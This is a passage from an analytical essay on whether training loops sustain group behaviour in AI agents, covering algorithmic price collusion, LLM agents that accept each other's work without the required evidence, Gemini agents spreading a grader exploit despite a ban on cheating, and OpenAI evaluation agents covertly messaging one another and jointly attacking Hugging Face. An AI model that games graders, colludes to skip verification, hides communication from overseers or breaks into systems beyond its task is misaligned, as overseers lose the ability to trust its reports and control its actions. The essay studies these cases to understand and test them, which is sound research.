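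*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment. Two programs set prices for rival products in a simulated market, and each learned from its own profit alone. They used Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That made 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each program's table.

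After each period, a seller revised one entry. If it charged price $a$ in situation $s$, earned profit $\pi$ and arrived in situation $s'$, the revision was

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+d\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the revision, and the last term estimates the best the seller can do from the new situation onwards. If a rival tends to retaliate after a price cut, low profits follow, which lowers this estimate and, with it, the entry for cutting the price. Sellers also tried random prices, often at first and less often over time.

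The sellers almost always settled above the competitive price, which is the price at which neither could gain in a single period by changing its own price alone. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive profit to what a monopolist owning both products would earn. They typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a stable outcome.

The sellers' success depended on conditions that the theory of repeated games requires. In this market, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is above about 0.4. In the main setting, the profit gain fell from over 80% at a discount factor of 0.95 to 16% at 0.35. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Both results suggest that responses to past prices helped keep prices up. The first is harder to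 interpret, because the discount factor also affects how quickly the table changes, and because the gain rose slightly at still lower values, which the theory does not predict.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller in each trained pair to cut its price for one period. The other seller responded by lowering its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, costing the seller 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers' prices fell even lower before recovering. The researchers argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

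### High prices without enforcement

Prices can also stay high because sellers haven't discovered that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that collusion is usually called "genuine" if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains it, and "spurious" if the algorithms merely miss a profitable price cut. Customers lose in either case, but the consequences of undercutting keep prices high only when the collusion is genuine.

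Spurious collusion can arise from a single unlucky trial. Suppose a short-sighted seller, which considers only the current period's profit, tries undercutting once, while its rival happens to be trying an even lower price. The seller earns nothing, so in its table the estimated profit is now near 0 for undercutting and 5 for the high price. Once both sellers return to the high price, undercutting would earn almost 10, but the seller no longer tries it.

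Sellers can avoid this mistake by updating their tables differently. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that short-sighted sellers priced competitively if they revised their estimates for every price they could have charged, not only the one they did. In the example, the seller would work out that undercutting the rival's high price would have earned almost 10. *Learning to Charge More* notes that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this literature, mentions simulations in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough.

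The case that collusion is a learning artefact is very strong for short-sighted sellers, because later punishment cannot matter to them. It is weaker for the patient sellers in the founding experiment. A seller that keeps trying random prices would disrupt genuine collusion too, so the absence of collusion when sellers keep exploring heavily does not show that it was spurious. Within the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, profit gains tended to be largest when sellers explored extensively before settling on a strategy, which is the reverse of what we would expect if collusion came only from too little search.

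### Is the rival's response a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, then froze the tables and examined them. They found the same response to a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. In the units of the simulation, sellers gained 0.035 on average in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. Even so, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that the sellers had learned a punishment scheme.

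One reason is that the rival also lowered its price when the experimenters forced a seller to *raise* its own to the monopoly level. This happened in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and Epivent and Lambin had found the same response earlier. The theory of repeated games allows a cartel to be protected this way, but it would be strange to punish a move that favours the cartel.

Another reason is that in 89% of pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 situations, so prices would have returned whatever had disturbed them. Calvano and colleagues found almost the same result in 92% of their sessions, and took it to mean that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation after any deviation. The overshooting does not show whether they were right, because the rival's price also drops below its starting point after a forced increase. But the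 structure of the tables does not fully explain the return, because pairs of random tables returned in only 70% of trials and took 14 periods on average, compared with five for trained pairs.

The most serious objection is that almost all the sellers could have made more profit by pricing differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each seller's best possible pricing plan against a partner whose strategy was held fixed. The plan could involve many price changes in a row. Following it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the original experiment's stopping rule, the average possible gain was still 10.4%.

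A single price cut can lose money even though a longer plan pays. In such decision problems, a better plan must contain at least one step that would be an improvement by itself. Here that step usually comes in a situation the pair seldom reaches, so the seller has little experience to base its estimates on. The sellers had learned not to cut their prices for one period, but they had not learned how to price well after a cut.

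Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices are "merely undisturbed" rather than enforced. This is right about the better plan, since no threat deters it and the sellers never found it, but it is less clearly right about single price cuts. To have a selected effect, the high price need only have done better than the alternatives the sellers actually tried, not every plan that someone could compute. If retaliation was already making price cuts unprofitable while the sellers were still experimenting, then avoiding retaliation helped to retain the high price. Calvano and colleagues report that cooperation does begin before experimentation fades, but forcing price cuts after training can't show how often retaliation changed a seller's estimates during training.

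Once experimentation ends, the loop has little further effect. *Learning to Charge More* describes play as locking in at that point. The pattern then lasts mainly because nothing is changing it, as in the repair team when every rollout contains checking.

### Partners from separate runs

A seller that has learned a general rule for rewarding and punishing rivals should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before further learning partly restored it. Eschenbaum and colleagues also changed the pairings, but with learning switched off, and found that prices fell, on average, to the competitive level. They concluded that the sellers had overfitted to their training partners.

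Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 2,000 random pairings of their frozen sellers. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These sellers shared a target price but lacked the shared responses that would have brought them back to it.

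Like the private conventions in Hanabi, these responses work only with the partner that learned them. The high price is therefore a collective pattern, which neither seller's table would produce with just any partner. This dependence on a partner does not make the responses an accident of learning. The Hanabi conventions had it too, and the score sustained them because they earned points.

The researchers also matched their frozen sellers with a program that played a grim trigger strategy. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. The researchers take this as evidence that the sellers had no working model of an opponent. But a frozen seller sees only the last two prices and cannot learn that its new rival will never cooperate again after being undercut, so the test may show little more than that the sellers are adapted to their old partners.

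Another result from Eschenbaum and colleagues is stronger evidence against punishment as the explanation for collusion. When each seller could see only its own last price, collusion did carry over to new partners. Such a seller cannot respond directly to a rival's price cut, so retaliation is not necessary for high prices. The high prices that carried over best were ones that direct retaliation could not have supported.

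By contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a frozen rule, learned by Q-learning in a simulated market, that made undercutting unprofitable for its competitors. After a price cut, the rule sets the competitive price for one period and then cooperates again. Such a short punishment deters undercutting only if the gain from it is small compared with the profit lost in the next period. In the example with a profit of 10 to split, it would never deter undercutting, because the seller would gain about 5 at once and lose only $5d$ later.

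Q-learning can therefore produce a punishment rule that works outside the pair that learned it, though it often doesn't. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also reports a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment among sellers that use neural networks. The 2026 audit covers only table-based sellers in one simulated market, so it doesn't show whether neural networks learn more selective responses.

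### Language-model sellers with frozen weights

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into almost the same market. They told each of two sellers to maximise its long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, a seller received up to 100 periods of past prices and of its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. The sellers could not message each other.

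Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, and the providers did not train on the sellers' queries. Any feedback between the sellers therefore came through the price history and the notes, which disappear when a run ends. A tendency to collude may have come from the models' original training, but nobody has traced it there.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that profit mattered most, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Pairs of sellers given the profit wording charged more and earned close to the monopoly profit. Their notes also contained more concern about price wars.

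To test whether such worries affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced a seller's notes. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by 0.039, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the sellers kept prices high partly because they expected a cut to provoke retaliation. Elster would call that explanation intentional rather than functional. It is also incomplete, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned price wars.

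Actual retaliation seems to have been mild. A seller with the profit wording lowered its price by about 0.10 for each unit its rival had cut in the previous period, while a seller with the sales wording lowered its price by 0.02. These figures describe ordinary price movements, and a drastic cut might have provoked a stronger response. Still, when a seller with the profit wording competed against one with the sales wording, the one with the sales wording charged less and earned more.

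As with helping, the habit that is better for the pair does worse than the other habit when a pair has one of each. If merchants copied the instructions of whichever seller in their own market earned most, the sales wording would spread, even though the sellers would earn more if they both had the profit wording.

Telling the sellers to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect on price. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Q-learning sellers, in contrast, earned much less when they discounted the future heavily. But the instruction did not specify a discount factor, and a seller that is only slightly impatient still has good reason to collude.

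GPT-4 is not the only model with this tendency. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording, and the average price was about 1.79. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, rather than what to charge, and they divided the market among themselves.

### Agents that approve each other's work

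Collusion need not depend on retaliation. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents that each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work, over ten episodes. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete record of that work, and the paper defines collusion as both agents accepting without it. In the setting where collusion arises, the record is too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But their reward depends on whether each verdict matches the actual quality of the work.

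Their first proposition shows why this happens. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. The agents were right about 87% of the time, so accepting earned 8.7 on average and rejecting, as the rule required, earned 1.3.

A penalty for accepting bad work solves the problem only if it is large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting incorrect work costs a further $\lambda$. Accepting without evidence still earns more on average as long as

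$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The limit is about 11 when $p$ is 0.87 and 36 when $p$ is 0.95. The more reliable the agents are at their tasks, the more the reward favours accepting work unchecked.

Like the language-model sellers, these agents received feedback through their context. No untrained agent accepted work without the record in the first episode, but every one had done so by the sixth. An agent that rejected correct work learned that its verdict had been wrong, often wrote itself a note that relaxed the rule, and then acted on the note. After an acceptance earned a reward, the agent accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shi and colleagues, which found such collusion in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

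Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B with a different score. Without the record, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, whether or not the work was correct. With the record, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The agents still saw the original reward during each episode, but the weight updates did not use it. On ten new task sequences, the share of episodes with collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%. The experiment covers only one environment and one rule, but it shows that weight updates can overcome feedback that acts through context.

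The researchers also paired trained agents with untrained ones.

| Agent giving the verdict | Its partner | Verdicts that accept without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

An agent's verdicts depended almost entirely on its own training rather than its partner's. When an agent accepted correct work, the pair's shared reward rose by the same amount whether or not its partner accepted too. This kind of collusion therefore resembles careful coding more than checking. The pair does better because each agent has a habit that would raise the reward with any competent partner. In contrast, each pricing program earned only its own profit, but a new partner was enough to destroy the pattern.

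The habit may also outlast its reward. Luo and colleagues report that Joshua Cahyono found agents that kept accepting unverified work after he removed the incentive and replaced the partner. In that case, the reward that formed the habit no longer explains why it continues.

### The cartel's goal and the sellers' own

If a cartel is a group agent that aims to maximise joint profit, that goal should predict what the sellers do when conditions change. The founding experiment lets us compare those predictions with the ones that follow from each seller pursuing its own profit.

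| Change | Prediction from joint profit | Prediction from own profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor reduced to 0.35 | Prices stay high | Prices fall | Profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% |
| No memory of past prices | Prices stay high | Prices become competitive | Close to competitive |
| Four sellers instead of two | Prices stay high | Collusion becomes harder | Profit gain fell from 85% to 56% |
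| Much lower costs for one seller | The cheaper producer sells more and the other less | Each seller must gain enough to stay | The costlier producer gained more in proportion, and the total gain was 71% |

Joint profit is highest at the monopoly price in every period, whatever the discount factor, so a cartel that aimed to maximise it would have no reason to lower its price when the discount factor falls. The result for four sellers is less decisive, because a larger market also needs much larger tables and is harder to learn. The result for unequal costs is stronger evidence. Maximising joint profit would require the higher-cost seller to give up sales, and Calvano and colleagues note that it might then earn less than under competition. The sellers instead settled on a division that gave it a disproportionate share of the gain but made the total gain smaller.

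The results fit better if we take the cartel's goal to be the highest joint profit its members will accept. But working out what they will accept requires knowing each member's own incentives, so the cartel's goal adds little. It is still a convenient summary for someone who knows only that prices are well above the competitive level.

The sellers' own incentives also fail to explain some of their behaviour. A seller that maximised its own profit would have found the plan that earned 17.5% more. Two patient sellers from separate runs have as much to gain from colluding as two that trained together, yet their prices collapse. Some GPT-4 sellers with the profit wording charged more than the monopoly price, which benefited neither the pair nor the individual seller. To predict prices in these cases, we also need to know what the sellers learned and with whom, or what their instructions said.

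## Can a training loop be recognised from behaviour, and what tests would show it?

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a training loop produced it. Without any weight updates, GPT-4 sellers kept prices high, and much larger groups of agents can develop roles, shared methods and even protest movements.

### An exploit that spread in 27 minutes

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises an experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, to which the software added every proof that the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating. The technology site tbreak adds that the agents had the same weights and core instructions but different, randomly assigned mathematical personas.

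After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. Its false proofs went into the library, other agents copied the method, and 27 minutes later the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. About 9% of the agents used the exploit freely, and another 5% used it after first refusing. Some of that 5% had watched cheating agents take one problem after another, which closed those problems to everyone else. Another 24% refused to cheat and opposed those who did by warning their peers, filing complaints and, in some cases, stopping work in protest. The other 62% never noticed the exploit.

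The exploit spread by a process much like selection. Agents tried different methods, only accepted proofs entered the library, and other agents copied what they found there. The exploit became more common because it passed the grader. On Garson's definition, passing the grader might even count as the exploit's function. But this loop ran through shared files. As far as the published accounts show, nobody trained the model during the run, so if someone had deleted the files and restarted with the same weights, an agent would have had to rediscover the exploit. If the developers had instead trained the model on the successful attempts, new agents would have been more likely to try the exploit from the start.

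A pattern can also pass from one run to the next without entering the weights. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agent that found the exploit recorded it in its own memory for use in future runs. To test what the weights retain, an experimenter therefore has to clear the agents' notes as well as the library.

The Next Web also reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. The repetition makes a fluke unlikely, but it isn't evidence of feedback. Elster's definition requires earlier instances of a pattern to help bring about later ones, and runs that use the same model, similar instructions and the same faulty grader can end the same way without influencing each other.

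The opposition had even less feedback to sustain it. The Indian Express reports that the opponents organised through the same channels that had carried the exploit. But nobody read their complaints during the run, and they could not remove false proofs or penalise cheats. Their protests brought them no reward and changed little. The opposition must have come mostly from what the agents started with, including their instructions and the model's earlier training. A group can therefore organise itself recognisably even when nothing in the situation rewards it for doing so.

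Evidence that teams outperform single agents doesn't reveal a training loop either. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. Scores rose most between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. These results support the claim that adding agents helps, mainly by getting work done faster. They don't show whether the model acquired any particular way of dividing work because that way had helped earlier teams.

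### Agents that should have worked alone

More evidence about training is available for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The agents found they could leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI provided for installing software.

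Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Coordinators assigned work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work traceable to one coordinator. The agents also adopted markers such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, though some ignored them.

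Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for what they called the "collective". Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Behaviour like this tempts people to say that the group had a goal of its own.

Much of this behaviour also made sense for each agent individually. Most agents that tried to cheat had received unintentionally impossible tasks, so a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The risky experiments fit this explanation less well, although an agent that expected to fail anyway had little to lose.

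In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Grinbaum (2026) describes the result as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Projects and conventions outlasted the agents that started them, and agents treated requests made in the group's name as reasons to act. But the group had no stable membership or unified decision procedure, so it would struggle to meet List's conditions for a group agent.

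Success doesn't explain why the attack persisted. Many agents already had the answer the grader required but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI, none of their further work improved their scores. If training contributed to the attack's persistence, it did so through what the model had learned before the evaluation.

### What the training could explain

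In interviews summarised by Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's models sometimes train alongside other agents, where they have tools for sending messages and are encouraged to achieve objectives together. He said this behaviour was very difficult to train because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

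Investigators at OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. They believe this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. It appeared on more than one service. Clark reports that in June, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used an obscure German wiki in a similar way, leaving about 18,000 posts.

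All this makes it plausible that training made the agents more inclined to look for peers and work with them. It doesn't show that training retained the pattern seen in July because that pattern had helped earlier groups. The agents might have learned to cooperate on tasks with a joint objective and then carried the habit into tasks that OpenAI meant them to do alone. In that case, training would have selected for cooperation on the joint tasks, and cooperation on the solo tasks would have been a side effect.

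Rewards for individual success could also have contributed. OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left itself a note as a memory aid and other agents came across it. This closely resembles the invented example of agents whose private notes happened to help their teammates. If a note helps its reader score well, an update on the reader's own score will make reading notes more likely, but it won't make writing notes for strangers more likely unless doing so also benefits the writer.

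The agents may instead have become better at finding places to communicate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives examples of training tasks in which agents earned reward by using parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Such probing increased during one training run. Agents that explore more will come across more messages, even if they are no more willing to cooperate than before.

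A rising rate of communication is consistent with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, investigators would need to compare the rewards for attempts at the same task with and without communication, and to know whether each reward was individual or joint. Wijk and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

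An outage in July came close to an experiment. Heavy use by the agents had brought the software service down, and the old messages disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt it. By 8 July agents had created a new board. They couldn't have been following instructions on the old one, so the tendency to make a board probably came from the weights, the impossible tasks or both. But nobody compared these agents with a model that had no multi-agent training, and if the weights already carried the tendency, the agents could have restored the board without a training loop.

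### Interventions and what the three views predict

Finding out whether feedback from training sustains a pattern requires changing the training. The repair team can serve as the test case for five such changes.

| Intervention | If selection gives the group its goal | If training selects only policies | If a goal must predict behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward each agent only for its own work | Checking declines if training had retained it for the team's sake | Checking lasts only as far as it pays each agent | After retraining, joint success predicts the team's choices less well |
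| Train checking away, then resume training on the shared reward | Checking returns because it raises the joint score | Checking returns if reporting and repairing both still earn reward | Even before retraining resumes, the team finds another way to catch faults |
| Leave checking possible but make it useless | Checking fades with further training, but a frozen team keeps it | The same | The team stops checking once it can tell that checks don't help |
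| Pair agents from separate runs | Checking may survive or fail, since selection can favour private signals | A habit that each policy has by itself survives | The new partners agree on new signals and reach the same result |
| Change what earns the joint score | Old habits continue until retraining | Each agent reacts as it learned to in similar contexts | The team redirects its work as soon as it learns of the change |

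The views in the second and third columns mostly lead to the same predictions about behaviour. Their supporters disagree about what to call that behaviour, which no experiment will settle. Experiments can show whether a pattern has a function for the group, which the selection view requires, and whether the group pursues a result flexibly, which the predictive view requires. If predictions based on a group goal kept succeeding where detailed predictions about each agent failed, that would count against the view that training selects only policies.

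**Individual rewards.** The developer can reward each agent only for the tests that cover functions it wrote itself. Checking then takes the checker's time without raising its reward. Rewarding each agent for its estimated contribution to the team's score would test nothing, because that kind of credit leaves the average update unchanged.

**Suppression.** To test the feedback, the developer can train the habit down, for example by penalising reports, then remove the penalty and see whether further training restores it. Blocking messages for a while and then allowing them again would show only whether the weights still hold the habit. Some checking must remain after the penalty for later updates to reinforce, but the habit might then return because the penalty hadn't fully erased it. A second copy of the weakened model, trained for just as long on a reward that checking cannot affect, would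 show how much of the recovery depends on the joint score.

The most direct test of the function claim is to **remove the benefit** of checking. A program could repair the usual faults in every team's code before grading, so that teams with and without a checker get the same score. Checking should also use some of the team's limited time. Otherwise the habit could persist after it became useless, because training would not select against it.

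One test is to pair agents from separate training runs. If the pattern fails between them, that does not rule out selection, as the collapse of collusion between newly paired sellers showed. What the agents do next is more informative. If their weights are frozen but they can still send messages, they may work out new signals and get the library repaired. That would be better evidence of a shared aim than a habit that happened to fit from the start.

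**A new objective.** Suppose the grader begins to count only 5 of the 37 tests. If every agent is notified, each can respond separately, and a group goal adds nothing to the explanation. A more revealing test would be to notify one agent, let it tell the others and then replace it. If the rest of the team kept working towards the new target and reassigned the missing agent's work, we would have some reason to say the team has that target. The experimenter should look for this before any retraining because, under all three views, retraining should change the behaviour.

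### A worked example with invented numbers

The following experiment is imaginary, as are all its numbers. It combines individual rewards with the removal of the benefit.

The experimenters start six training runs from the same base model, each with its own random seed, and give the repair teams a shared reward. The base model checks in 35% of attempts. After 200 updates, the average is 60.5%. They then copy each run's weights three times and train each copy for another 200 updates under one of three conditions.

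- **Control:** after the team hands in its code, a program repairs a few faults that checkers never find. The team still shares one score, and checking still raises it.
- **Benefit removed:** the program instead repairs the faults that checkers do find, whether or not anyone reported them.
- **Own reward:** the program works as in the control condition, but each agent is scored only on the functions it wrote.

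Automatic repairs make the task easier, so checking might decline in the second condition merely because scores had gone up. The control condition therefore has its own program, which the experimenters adjust to raise average scores about as much as the other program does. The agents never see either program at work, and checking takes time from writing in every condition.

At the end, the experimenters freeze the weights, switch off both programs, and record how often each version checks during 500 attempts at new tasks.

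| Training run | Before copying | Control | Benefit removed | Own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 55% | 64% | 30% | 41% |
| 5 | 60% | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| 6 | 63% | 72% | 36% | 43% |
| Average | 60.5% | 67.7% | 43.7% | 49.0% |

Removing the benefit lowers the rate of checking by an average of 24 percentage points compared with the control. Treating the six within-run differences as the data gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 36 points. The experimenters could conclude from this that the effect on the score had been helping to sustain the habit.

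Checks still help the team under individual rewards, but the last column shows that the rate of checking is 18.7 points below the control, with an interval of about 10 to 27. So the benefit to the team explains much of the checking. If checking had stayed near 68% under individual rewards and fallen only when the benefit disappeared, the better explanation would have been that checking benefited the agents that did it, as speed benefits each deer in a fast herd.

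Checking persists in every condition. The base model already checked at a rate of 35% before reinforcement learning, so the shared reward cannot explain that portion. The remaining excess above 35% may mean 200 updates were too few to undo the habit.

The effect of removing the benefit varies widely between runs. It lowers checking by only 5 points in run 5, but by 36 in run 6. An experimenter with data only from run 6 could use its 500 attempts per condition to calculate an interval of 36 plus or minus 6 points. That narrow interval would describe only one run. Estimating what usually happens when someone trains such a team would require more runs, not more attempts per run. The results from *Avalon-M1* have the same limitation.

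Even this experiment would establish only a function. To look for a goal, the experimenters could take the frozen control versions, block all reports and see whether the writers began to test their own code. They would have to give the base model the same test, because it might also begin to test its own code.

### Teamwork that comes from elsewhere

A division of labour that resembles a company's is weak evidence of selection, because a language model has already learned about human teams from its training text. Grinbaum points out that the OpenAI agents had learned words such as "commitment", "veto", "team" and "owner" from human text, and that the social order that emerged between them was built from this material. Experimenters can measure how often the base model already behaves this way and study only the change. They can also look for patterns that no human text would suggest, such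 as an arbitrary code of file tags.

Agents' own writing may add to this problem. If a developer trained a new model on web pages that included the agents' posts on the German wiki, the model could learn their way of pooling answers by imitation. The habit would then have passed between models through reused interaction data, although nobody planned or rewarded it.

Prompts can also produce much of a pattern of behaviour. According to tbreak, the researchers told the Gemini agents that they were peers at a scientific conference, and one of the protesters called the conference a sham. People expect scientists at a conference to object to fraud. The same weights might produce less protest if the instructions described the agents as assembly-line workers, so an experimenter should vary the setting and role names before attributing the behaviour to training.

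The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and teammates, can matter as much. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the cybersecurity evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and system prompt used for ChatGPT. This result concerns break-ins, not coordination, but it shows how much behaviour can change without retraining. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. A team could therefore seem to gain or lose skill because someone changed how the harness presents its members to each other. To rule this out, experimenters should use each harness to test the versions from before and after training.

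Agents with identical weights also tend to react alike. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from context may be correlated across instances of a model. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the OpenAI message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The messages clearly influenced many of them, but some might have tried something similar on their own when faced with an impossible task. An experimenter could estimate how many by running the same number of agents on the same tasks in a secure simulation where they can't read each other's messages.
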